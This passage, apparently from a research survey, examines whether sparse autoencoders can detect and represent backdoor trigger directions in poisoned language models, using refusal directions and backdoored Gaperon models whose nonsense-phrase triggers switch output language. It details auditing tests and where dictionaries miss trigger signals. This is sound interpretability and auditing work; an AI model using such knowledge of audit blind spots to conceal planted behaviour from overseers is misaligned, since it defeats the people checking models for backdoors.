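Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They took about 247,000 activations from ordinary text in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, computed each SAE's error $e$, and fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation $x$:

$$e = Bx + e_{\text{nonlinear}} .$$

The linear part, $Bx$, accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A missed feature can produce linear error of this kind. Suppose the SAE has no latent for a feature along a unit vector $u$, and $u$ is nearly perpendicular to the other active features. The error then contains about $(u\cdot x)\,u$, which is linear in $x$. Errors from latents switching on and off are harder to predict with a linear function of $x$.

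The linear part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size relative to the activations, as long as L0 was fixed. In other layers, it decreased somewhat. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote their fit for the total unexplained fraction of an SAE with $M$ latents:

$$U(M) = 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317} .$$

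This gives about 31% for SAEs with 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million. Massive activations probably have little effect on these figures, since the SAEs come from Gemma Scope.

To explain the pattern, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of features, with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, plus a dense component $r(x)$ that no small set of directions can represent. If the SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, its error is

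$$e = \sum_{i>m} a_i u_i \;+\; r(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\le m} \big(a_i u_i - f_i d_i\big).$$

The first sum contains the features not yet learned, and the last contains the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. Engels and colleagues infer that the unlearned features are mainly in the linear part of the error, because only that part shrinks as the SAE learns more features. They suggest that the nonlinear part consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes.

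They tested this by training new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about five percentage points easier to interpret. These differences match the prediction but are small. Simulations based on real SAE latents also supported the interpretation, but simulations with random directions did not behave as the theory predicted.

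Replacing the encoder with a search reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear part consists of the SAE's mistakes, those mistakes may come more from wrong directions in the dictionary than from the encoder's choice of latents.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained only on medical text. Its results fit the idea that the linear part of an SAE's error contains unlearned features. On medical text, the specialised SAEs explained 15–20% more variance, and their remaining error was less linearly predictable. The general SAEs seem to lack features that they would have learned from more relevant training text.

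The constant part of the error is less well understood. Shi and colleagues caution that the 18.6% floor is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, so other methods might get below it. Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs do badly on the same tokens as small ones. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar correlation between SAEs and a different sparse method, and mentions extremely rare features as one possible cause.

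The analysis so far uses errors on ordinary text. If that text never activates a trigger-specific direction $v$, then $v$ adds nothing to those errors, and an auditor can't find it by splitting the error into two parts. If activations on clean text never vary along $v$, she also can't use the fitted matrix to learn how the SAE would handle that direction. She needs prompts that contain the trigger to do either.

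### Looking for the direction in the dictionary

Someone who knows the trigger can use four more direct tests. From weakest to strongest, she can:

1. find the highest cosine between the trigger's direction and any latent;
2. count how many latents it takes to rebuild that direction;
3. check whether the behaviour survives splicing;
4. check whether the reconstruction error alone can restore the behaviour.

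Looking for a close latent and counting latents both require an estimate of $v$, usually the mean difference. To compute it, a researcher averages the activations at the last token of the trigger over many prompts, does the same with a harmless nonsense phrase in place of the trigger, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the comparison prompts had no odd phrase, the difference would also include whatever the model uses to represent odd phrases in general.

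She also needs enough pairs of prompts to estimate the direction accurately. Suppose the trigger moves the activation by 10 units on average, and the difference for a single pair deviates from that average by about 20 units in a random direction. Averaging 100 pairs leaves about 2 units of noise, so the estimate has a cosine of about 0.98 with the true direction. With four pairs, the noise is 10 units and the cosine is about 0.71, so even a latent that matched the true direction exactly would look like a mediocre match.

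She can now compute the cosine between her estimate and every decoder direction, and take the highest. *Domain-specific SAEs* uses the same measure to check whether latents learned from physics textbooks are new or resemble ones that a general SAE already had. A cosine of 0.95 would show that the dictionary contains the direction, but not that the latent fires when it should. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features, each of which had a matching latent at a cosine above 0.90. Two of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present in a well-trained SAE, and up to 17 never did in a degraded one.

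A low cosine with every latent doesn't prove that the direction is missing, because several latents might represent it together. For example, a sum of four equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each, but four latents, one for each feature, can rebuild it exactly. A latent can also absorb part of a more specific feature. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), if a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, an optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" has to mix some of the labrador direction into that latent.

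To deal with such combinations, one can count the latents that a search over the frozen dictionary needs to rebuild $v$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random dictionary needs well over a hundred latents to capture half of the squared length, so it would be impressive if four captured 80%. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* notes that a high count may mean the dictionary lacks the concept or has split it across many latents. The two are almost equally bad for an auditor, because she can't recognise a trigger from a hundred latents that each represent something else.

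The search ignores the encoder. To include it, she can reconstruct every triggered and control activation with the SAE, then compare the mean difference of the reconstructions with the original mean difference. The same post uses this method on a model's direction for refusing requests. The method avoids the problem Mayne and colleagues found with feeding a difference vector straight into an encoder, although they note that using two reconstructions introduces two sets of errors. She should compare lengths as well as directions. If the trigger moves the activations by 10 units but the reconstructions by only 1 unit in the same direction, the cosine is 1 even though 90% of the movement is missing.

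### Whether the behaviour survives splicing

A researcher can test whether the reconstruction carries enough of the signal to trigger the behaviour by replacing the original activations with it and measuring the attack success rate. This test is needed because finding a latent close to $v$, or a short list of latents, does not show that the signal is strong enough. If the rate falls only from 98% to 90%, the latents together carry most of what the later layers need, regardless of their individual cosines with $v$.

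If the rate falls to 5%, splicing may simply have damaged the model. SAE errors can be large enough to make this a serious possibility. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained in a model's first layer and 53% in layer 22, on the study's prompts.

Antoun and colleagues guard against a version of this problem when they switch off latents to see whether the language switch stops. They count the result only if the model still switches language at least half the time with the full SAE reconstruction. Otherwise, they might attribute an effect of the SAE itself to those latents. Some of their SAEs trained without triggers failed this check. Failing it is a reason to discard an experiment, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour disappeared.

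Testing whether a direction is missing requires a control task that calls for the same output without the trigger. If the trigger switches the model's language to French, for example, a researcher could ask in plain English for a French translation and splice in the SAE's reconstruction as in the trigger test. If the model still translates well but no longer responds to the trigger, the SAE has probably lost something specific to the trigger. If the model can't translate either, the test can't show whether the SAE lost anything specific to the trigger.

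She can reduce the damage by splicing in the SAE only at the trigger's last token, provided the signal passes through that token, as it does in Gaperon-8B. She can also compare the SAE's effect with that of a random change of the same size, though the result depends on the type of random change. Engels and colleagues write that SAE errors at first seemed unusually harmful compared with random noise, but that this effect disappeared when researchers used differences between real activations as the noise.

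Splicing can also make a behaviour more common for reasons unrelated to the signal she is looking for. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested 48 crosscoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, on a model trained to use tools. Replacing activations with reconstructions made the model better at calling tools every time, and the gain had almost no correlation with reconstruction error. She should therefore also measure the behaviour on untriggered prompts after splicing. If the spliced model writes French after any nonsense phrase, a high attack success rate doesn't show that the latents represent the trigger.

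### Whether the error alone restores it

Adding the whole error back to a triggered reconstruction always restores the behaviour, since $\hat{x}' + e' = x'$ by definition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses this fact to insert SAEs into a model without changing its output. A useful test therefore has to separate the error from the latents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) introduced related tests of whether reconstructions are sufficient and necessary for a behaviour.

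One way to separate them is to use two matched prompts, one with the trigger and one with a harmless phrase. Let $\hat{x}$ and $e$ be the reconstruction and error without the trigger, and $\hat{x}'$ and $e'$ the same quantities with it. She swaps the errors and runs the rest of the model on each of the two combinations:

- $\hat{x} + e'$ contains the trigger's effect on the error but not its effect on the latents.
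- $\hat{x}' + e$ contains its effect on the latents but not its effect on the error.

If only $\hat{x} + e'$ produces the behaviour, the SAE has left the essential part of the signal in the error. If only $\hat{x}' + e$ does, the latents carry that part. If both do, the latents and the error each carry enough of the signal to produce the behaviour alone. If neither does, the signal may be split between them. For example, if the later layers need 6 units of the signal and the latents and the error carry 5 each, neither is enough.

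Swapping errors should do much less general damage than splicing, because each combination still includes an error from a similar prompt. The error often contains information the model needs for ordinary tasks. In circuit experiments by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Shi and colleagues summarise, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

She should repeat the swap with errors from other nonsense phrases, to check that the effect is specific to the trigger. She can also add only the part of the error along $v$, which is $(v\cdot e')\,v$, to the spliced reconstruction. If this restores the behaviour, the missing part of $v$ was the cause.

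If the trigger's signal is in the reconstruction error, an investigator still needs to search the frozen dictionary to tell whether the dictionary lacks the direction or the encoder missed it.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is the trigger's signal, the model needs the second to write fluently in any language, and the third has no effect. The model writes gibberish if the second coordinate is below 4. Otherwise it writes French if the first is at least 6, and English if not. An untriggered prompt gives (0, 5, 0) and a triggered one gives (10, 5, 0), so $v$ is (1, 0, 0).

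The SAE has a latent with decoder direction (0.96, 0, 0.28). Its cosine with $v$ is 0.96, the highest of any latent, and it can capture 92% of the squared length of $v$ on its own. By both measures, the dictionary contains the trigger's direction. On the triggered prompt, the latent has a value of 9.6, which adds about 9.2 to the first coordinate and 2.7 to the third. But the SAE always reconstructs the second coordinate as 3 instead of 5.

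| Activation passed on | Signal | Fluency | Third coordinate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, triggered ($x'$) | 10 | 5 | 0 | French |
| Spliced, triggered ($\hat{x}'$) | 9.2 | 3 | 2.7 | Gibberish |
| Triggered latents, untriggered error ($\hat{x}' + e$) | 9.2 | 5 | 2.7 | French |
| Untriggered latents, triggered error ($\hat{x} + e'$) | 0.8 | 5 | −2.7 | English |

After splicing, the attack success rate is zero, so an auditor who relied on this test alone would conclude that the SAE had missed the trigger. The control would give her reason to doubt that conclusion, because the spliced model would also write gibberish when asked for a French translation. Swapping the errors shows that the SAE did capture the trigger, since the triggered latents produce French when combined with a normal error and the triggered error alone does not.

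The tests can also disagree the other way round. Suppose the trigger moves the activation by 10 units along a direction that has no effect on the output and that the dictionary lacks, and by 4 units along a direction that causes the switch to French and that one latent matches perfectly. The mean difference combines both movements, so its cosine with that latent is only 0.37, and the latent captures 14% of its squared length. The dictionary seems to lack the trigger's direction, yet the behaviour survives splicing because the reconstruction keeps the 4 units that cause the switch.

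Real models can have a similar imbalance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the directions for various concepts into a small component, chosen for its influence on the model's later words, and a remainder. The small component had only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's small component put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An auditor can run a similar test on a trigger by removing, in separate runs, the part of $v$ that the dictionary captures and the part it misses. If removing the missed part doesn't stop the behaviour, she has little reason to worry that the dictionary lacks that part.

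## What happens when the training text is short of a concept?

To test whether a dictionary is missing a direction, researchers need to know the direction already. Refusal is the best-measured stand-in for a trigger. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Removing that direction from the activations tends to make the model comply. Refusal therefore affects behaviour, as a trigger does, and it is rare in the web text used to train most SAEs, because few web pages show a chatbot refusing a request.

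### One refusal direction, two dictionaries

In 2024, four researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both were plain ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, much of it from the web, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers wrapped the Pile documents in the model's chat formatting, so a lack of formatting markers can't explain the results.

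| SAE's training text | L0 on chats | Explained variance on chats | L0 on web text | Explained variance on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75 | 75.4% | 63 | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but only by about six points of explained variance. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction.

The team estimated that direction, $r$, from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, by averaging the difference between the activations at the last token. For each SAE, they then ranked the latents by how much their average value differed between the two sets of instructions. They took the top $k$ latents and chose new weights $c_i$ to make the relative error as small as possible:

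$$\frac{\big\|\,r-\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, d_i\,\big\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to beat a single latent from the chat SAE.

The ratio of 32 to one is less dramatic than it sounds, because the model has only 1,024 dimensions. In a space that small, the best 32 of 32,768 random latents would capture a little over a quarter of the squared length of any direction, and a single latent with a cosine of 0.55 to that direction would capture more. The latents were also ranked rather than chosen as the best set, and a proper search might have needed fewer than 32. The result shows that the web-text SAE had no compact way to represent refusal among its most responsive latents, but it doesn't show that the chat SAE had a near-perfect one.

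What the latents fired on supports the same conclusion. The chat SAE's top two latents fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The web-text SAE's top two fired on formatting tokens at the end of the chatbot's replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Its closest match to the refusal direction was a latent for mentions of harm, which fired on words such as "bomb". An auditor would have found a latent with a sensible label, but for a broader concept than the one the model uses to refuse.

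The team also tested whether the closest latent in each SAE affected behaviour. They removed its decoder direction $d$ from every activation $x$, at every token and layer:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x-(x\cdot d)\,d .$$

On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the web-text latent's direction, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself. The score measures only refusals, and the team only spot-checked the quality of the model's answers.

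They explain this by the frequency rule for latents. General mentions of harm are common on the web, while harmful instructions are not, so a latent for harm in general reduces the loss more than a latent for harmful instructions.

Yeo and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs and versions of them fine-tuned on the same collection of chats. The cosine between the refusal direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 for the original SAEs and 0.98 for the fine-tuned ones. In squared length, about 26% of the original SAEs' reconstructed direction was orthogonal to the refusal direction, compared with 4% after fine-tuning. So SAEs trained mostly on web text can preserve much of a direction that is scarce in that text, at least if the number of latents doesn't matter. The Gemma Scope SAEs were also trained on at least ten times as much text as the Qwen SAEs.

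The usual scores again did not reflect the improvement. When Yeo and colleagues spliced the SAEs into the model and ran it on harmful prompts, its loss was slightly higher with the fine-tuned SAEs than with the originals.

### The text mattered more than the model

The Qwen team then trained two more SAEs on the base model that the chat model was made from. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as a chatbot. They trained one SAE on the chats and the other on the Pile, with the same tokens and settings as before. In every case, they took the refusal direction from the chat model.

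The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed that direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, and it had a latent closer to the direction. The training text therefore mattered more than whether the SAE's activations came from the model under study. An SAE trained on a smaller dataset, about 100 million tokens of users' instructions alone, also beat the web-text SAE.

For an auditor, this is a reason to worry about clean text even if she trains her SAE on the suspect model itself.

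Adding the trigger to the SAE's training text probably wouldn't be enough if the auditor used a clean model. A base model has learned about dangerous requests, and about people declining them, from ordinary writing. Chat training seems to build on directions that were already there, which may be why a base-model SAE can represent refusal once the text contains enough harmful requests. Nothing comparable in a clean model's training would give it a direction for switching to French in response to a nonsense phrase. If poisoning created that direction, the auditor needs both the suspect model and text that activates the direction.

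The evidence comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and text. The same web-text SAE also did worse in both of the main comparisons. SAEs that differ only in their random seed can have quite different latents, so that SAE may have done worse by chance. The Gemma results make it less likely that chance explains the benefit of chat data, but Yeo and colleagues did not repeat the crossed comparison.

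### Adding the missing text

If scarcity is the problem, adding text about the concept should help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an informal test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the SAE with 34 million latents had few specific to biological weapons, and the most relevant ones covered dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text about the topic to the SAE's training data, the most useful latent for recognising harmful prompts responded specifically to text about modifying pathogens. This resembles the change from "harm" to "harmful request" in the Qwen SAEs. The test was qualitative and doesn't show how many new latents appeared.

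In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such latents help detect harmful prompts. Adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved the classifiers on every test set except the one written by people. The added text and the other test sets were all synthetic, so some of the improvement may come from their similar style.

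They also found that a classifier that used only the reconstruction error did about as well as one that used the latents or the original activations. They suggest that the L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a trace of every feature in the error. If so, finding a concept in the error doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks it.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) froze a general SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B and trained a second SAE, with just 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's reconstruction error on a billion tokens of specialised text. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. About five of the extra latents fire on each token.

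| Text | Explained variance, general SAE | With 1,024 extra latents |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

On general text, the extra latents changed the score by at most 0.2 points. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the UN debates raised its score there to 85.0%, but lowered its score on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. An auditor who fine-tunes a whole SAE to investigate one suspicion could therefore lose latents that she needs to investigate another.

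A more drastic option is to drop the general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained its medical SAEs on only about 50 million tokens of questions and answers, roughly a hundredth of what Gemma Scope used, and they outperformed Gemma Scope on medical text. One of the medical latents responds to infectious mononucleosis, whereas the Gemma Scope latents that fired on the same text included ones for the word "often" and "a" and "an". Some of the advantage may come from the uniform question format, which leaves fewer kinds of text to represent.

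### Finding text from a few examples

These methods need a large amount of text about the concept. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoding Dark Matter*, 2024) start with a few examples, search the model's pretraining text for similar passages, and fine-tune a general SAE on them. In one test, they used five short professional biographies to find 8 million tokens of similar text. They then used the resulting SAEs to repair a profession classifier that had learned to rely on gender because its training examples were all male professors and female nurses.

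After the researchers switched off latents related to gender, accuracy on the worst-scoring group (such as male nurses) was 76.0% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards reduced the difference to half a point. The specialised SAEs also had more active latents on this text, 908 compared with 602.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss to give rare concepts more weight. Instead of averaging the losses $L_i$ of the $N$ examples in a batch, they use

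$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\Big).$$

The new loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero, and approaches the largest loss in the batch as $t$ grows. Suppose nine tokens have a loss of 1 and a tenth, containing a rare concept, has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives the tenth token 10% of the weight in the update, while the new loss with $t=1$ gives it 86%. In a small test on children's stories, a very large $t$ reduced the error on rare words but slightly increased the average error.

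This could help with a trigger that appears in the training text a few times and causes a large error. But if a trigger occurs once in a billion tokens and each batch has 4,096 tokens, only about one batch in 240,000 contains it. Searching for similar passages requires an example to start from.

### More of the right text has limits

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from the probe's training data. Single latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap.

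Including the probe's own training prompts in the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, and neither did first resetting some of the latents, which should have made room for new concepts. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the activations, and fine-tuning reduced this loss only to 0.039. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that noise could have hidden small effects. They also point out that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it.

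Researchers who expect to need a concept now often include some text about it in the SAE's training data. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes SAEs trained on 500 million activations, of which about 0.5%, or about 2.5 million, came from text showing misaligned behaviour. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes a mixture with 1% of such text. A random sample of a poisoned corpus, by contrast, might contain only a few triggers.

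### A latent can exist and still not turn up

A concept may also have different latents in different kinds of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents for those that indicate whether a model can answer a question. They selected latents using 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested them on four other datasets.

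On the original kind of question, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. Results on other kinds of question varied widely. Several latents also worked on equations with an undefined variable but did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The probes were also unreliable, doing badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and of people with invented names. Combining several latents improved the score on the original questions but did not raise the best score on the others.

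Yet when Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with over 80% accuracy. The dictionary had useful latents for all five kinds of question, but searching with one kind did not find the latents that worked for the others. Transfer isn't always this poor. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the latents of an SAE trained on chats had similar accuracy on three very different datasets.

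An auditor who looks for a general "backdoor" latent could run into the same problem. A latent she identifies using a model that writes insecure code in 2024 may not activate when a different trigger makes a model switch languages, even if the dictionary has a good latent for that trigger.

### Where refusal differs from a trigger

Refusal is scarce in web text, but people do decline requests in novels and on forums, and websites warn readers not to try dangerous things. A wider dictionary, a longer training run or a different loss can help the autoencoder learn more from these examples, but not from a trigger that never occurs in the training text.

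Refusal is also made up of ordinary concepts. Yeo and colleagues found that some of the latents behind refusal in Llama 3.1 8B fire on web text that advises caution or restricts what people may do. They also found separate latents for harm that help activate the refusal latents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes latents shared by all kinds of refusal from latents specific to one kind. An SAE trained on web text can therefore approximate refusal with latents for harm, caution and rules. A direction that poisoning created for a nonsense phrase may have no such parts, so its cosine would probably be lower than the 0.86 for refusal in Gemma.

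Image data allows a closer test because researchers can withhold a whole class of pictures from training. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that SAEs can reuse latents for a withheld class, but that these latents may cover only part of it. However, the withheld class shares shapes and textures with familiar ones, while a trigger-specific direction may not share features with the clean data.

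## What changed when dictionaries were trained with and without the trigger?

Refusal is rare in web text, but a planted trigger can be missing from it entirely. Antoun and colleagues tested that case in *LLM Forensics* (September 2026) by training SAEs on the backdoored Gaperon models, using text with no triggers, a few triggers or many. They then looked for latents that responded to the trigger and tested whether those latents controlled the language switch. Some SAEs trained on text without any triggers still had latents that detected the trigger fairly well in the middle of the model. It is much less clear whether those SAEs captured the signal that causes the switch.

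### The three training texts

The text came from Mix 4, one of Gaperon's pretraining mixtures. Antoun and colleagues removed the triggers from one version, left a second as it was (about 0.02% triggered) and added triggered examples to a third (about 1%). The same backdoored model processed all three versions, so only the text differed.

Each SAE was trained on 4 billion tokens, in windows of 1,024. If the percentages refer to windows, the ordinary mix contained about 800 triggers and the enriched mix about 39,000.

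Most of the comparison uses Gaperon-8B at layers 15 and 26. At each layer, the team trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, with either 32,768 or 131,072 latents. They used two designs: JumpReLU, with L0 targets listed as 1 and 5, and a Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK limit of 10 or 100 active latents per token. A full sweep therefore had 12 SAEs of each design. The team also trained SAEs on Gaperon-1B and tried Gaperon-24B, where training didn't converge reliably.

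### Detecting, steering and ablating

To find latents that detect a trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 examples of pretraining text without triggers. If a latent fires on a share $R$ of the triggered prompts, and a share $P$ of its counted firings are on triggered prompts, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The translation examples lower the score of any latent that fires whenever the model is about to change language.

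The team then took the highest-scoring latents, up to ten with scores above 0.05, and ran two tests on 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. In the steering test, they left out the trigger and added one latent's decoder direction to the activations at four strengths. An automatic classifier checked whether the model continued in the target language. In the ablation test, they appended the trigger, spliced in the SAE and set the chosen latents to zero. They ran this test only if the spliced model still switched to the target language at least half the time.

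The table gives the best result for each measure in Gaperon-8B. Steering is the share of trigger-free prompts that continued in the target language, and ablation is the percentage-point fall in switching. The ordinary and enriched columns cover only JumpReLU SAEs.

| Layer and measure | No triggers | Ordinary mix | Enriched mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, French F1 | 0.82 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| 15, German F1 | 0.91 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
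| 26, French F1 | 0.17 | 0.296 | 0.868 |
| 15, steering into French | 91% | 95% | 89% |
| 15, steering into German | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 15, French ablation | none reported | 38 | 79 |
| 15, German ablation | none reported | 2 | 92 |
| 26, French ablation | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 26, German ablation | 53 | 62 | 73 |

These are the best scores from many SAEs, so one column can mix results from different SAEs. Each steering figure is the best of up to 40 combinations of latent and strength per SAE. Luck could explain a rate of a few percent, but not 91%. The published confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts, not the effect of picking the best SAE.

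### Better detectors, and latents that control the switch

At layer 15, removing the triggers from the training text lowered the best French F1 by about 0.13 and the best German F1 by about 0.04. If the best French latent fired on all 5,000 triggered prompts, an F1 of 0.82 would mean about 2,200 false firings. Under the same assumption, an F1 of 0.91 for German would mean about 1,000 false firings.

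Training on the ordinary mix worked better than the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet would suggest. The mix had 800 triggers in 4 billion tokens, or one in about 5 million. By that rule, the trigger is at least 40 times too rare to get its own latent in an SAE with 131,072 latents. A strong signal could make up some of the difference. But clean text alone may already give an SAE latents that come close to detecting the phrase, a simpler explanation that the trigger-free SAEs support.

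The best score also overstates how reliable the ordinary mix was. The median French F1 across its 12 JumpReLU SAEs at layer 15 was only 0.32, so most of them had no good detector. Adding extra triggers to the mix helped nearly every SAE at that layer and raised the median to 1.00. At layer 26 it helped only some SAEs, raising the best French F1 from 0.30 to 0.87 but leaving the median at 0.13.

Enrichment had a larger effect on ablation at layer 15. For French, the largest reduction in switching grew from 38 points (95% interval 26 to 50) to 79 points (70 to 87). For German, it grew from 2 points to 92, even though the ordinary mix had already produced a German detector with an F1 of 0.946. It may therefore take only a few hundred triggers to produce a latent that recognises the trigger, but many more to produce one that controls the behaviour.

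The German steering results show the opposite. No SAE trained with triggers on the 8B model could steer more than 7% of clean prompts into German, whereas one trained without them steered 93%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that steering into German is hard because Gaperon's training data contained so little German. That can't be the whole explanation, since adding the right direction evidently made the model write German.

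How the team selected latents may explain the difference. They steered only with the latents that best distinguished triggered prompts from the controls. In an SAE with dedicated trigger latents, those would rank highest, and a general latent for writing German might not be selected. Without dedicated trigger latents, the general one could be selected. If so, the 93% shows only that an SAE can learn about German from clean text, which was already expected. A general German latent should also steer a model with no backdoor toward German.

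### What a perfect detector shows

In the enriched SAEs at layer 15, detectors in the attention and MLP outputs scored as well as those in the residual stream, with F1 up to 1.000. But switching off the attention and MLP detectors lowered the rate of French or German by at most 4 points. This fits the finding in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that no MLP between layers 5 and 30 adds to the French signal. The MLP at layer 15 can respond to a signal in the residual stream without contributing to it.

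After the team spliced in the attention and MLP SAEs, the model still switched in response to 91–100% of triggered prompts. This is little evidence that those SAEs represent the trigger, because replacing an MLP's output with a reconstruction doesn't change what earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. The model might have kept switching even if the SAEs had represented nothing about the trigger.

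The best trigger-free detectors at layer 15 were both at these sites, the French one in the attention outputs and the German one in the MLP outputs. They show that training on clean text can produce a latent that responds to the trigger, but not that such a latent represents the signal the later layers need.

It is also unclear what these latents respond to. The controls were translations and ordinary pretraining text, and included no other pseudo-Latin phrases, so a latent for strange Latin, or for capitalised words in no known language, could score very well against them. One result from the enriched SAEs is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In the residual SAE with 32,768 latents and a listed L0 of 1, the same latent was the best detector of both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Firing on one trigger doesn't lower the latent's score for the other,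 because the controls contain neither.

Such a latent could represent a general "trigger" state that the model developed during poisoning, or just an odd phrase. Antoun and colleagues favor a shared component for detecting triggers. In their layer-by-layer SAEs for the 8B model, latents with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers appeared in 13 of the 27 comparable layers. They found none in the 10 comparable layers of the 1B model. Testing the latent on a few hundred prompts that end in invented Latin would help distinguish the two explanations.

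### Splicing in the trigger-free dictionaries

The missing signal should matter most in the residual stream. At layer 15, the team spliced in the two trigger-free residual SAEs that steered best, and the triggered model then switched to French on only 16% of prompts and to German on none. Both rates are below the required 50%, so no ablation result for these SAEs counts.

The trigger's signal was probably in the reconstruction error. The SAEs trained without the trigger had latents that could make the model write French or German, but they did not adequately represent the signal that normally activates those languages. Antoun and colleagues describe these SAEs in roughly the same way.

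Some SAEs trained on the enriched text lost the behaviour as well. These are the four residual JumpReLU SAEs at layer 15 from that condition, with the share of triggered prompts that switched before and after ablation:

| Latents | Listed L0 | F1, French and German | French, spliced → ablated | German, spliced → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 and 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 92% → 0% |
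| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 and 1.000 | 89% → 28% | 92% → 0% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0% | 33% |

The two SAEs with a listed L0 of 5 were trained on thousands of triggered examples and had perfect detectors for both triggers. Splicing them in still eliminated the French switch and most of the German one. So a low switching rate after splicing doesn't by itself show that the training text lacked the trigger.

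The comparison depends on the listed L0 of the trigger-free SAEs, but *LLM Forensics* gives neither that nor their width when it discusses those runs. If their listed L0 was 5, they did about as badly as the enriched SAEs with the same setting, and the splicing result is no evidence that the missing triggers mattered. If it was 1, the enriched SAEs with that setting kept 82–92% of the behaviour while the trigger-free ones kept 16% and 0%, and the training text is the most likely cause. A listed L0 of 1 is somewhat more plausible because the only enriched SAE that steered well used it, but a single SAE is weak evidence.

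A control task would have helped here too. The team used translations to select latents, but the splicing results don't show whether the spliced model could still translate into French when asked.

The results differed at layer 26, where the trigger-free SAEs had no good detector for French. The best latent had an F1 of 0.17. If it fired on every triggered prompt, more than 90% of its counted firings were on controls. Yet splicing in the best residual SAEs left triggered switching at 75% for French and 92% for German. Setting at most ten latents to zero then reduced both rates to 39%.

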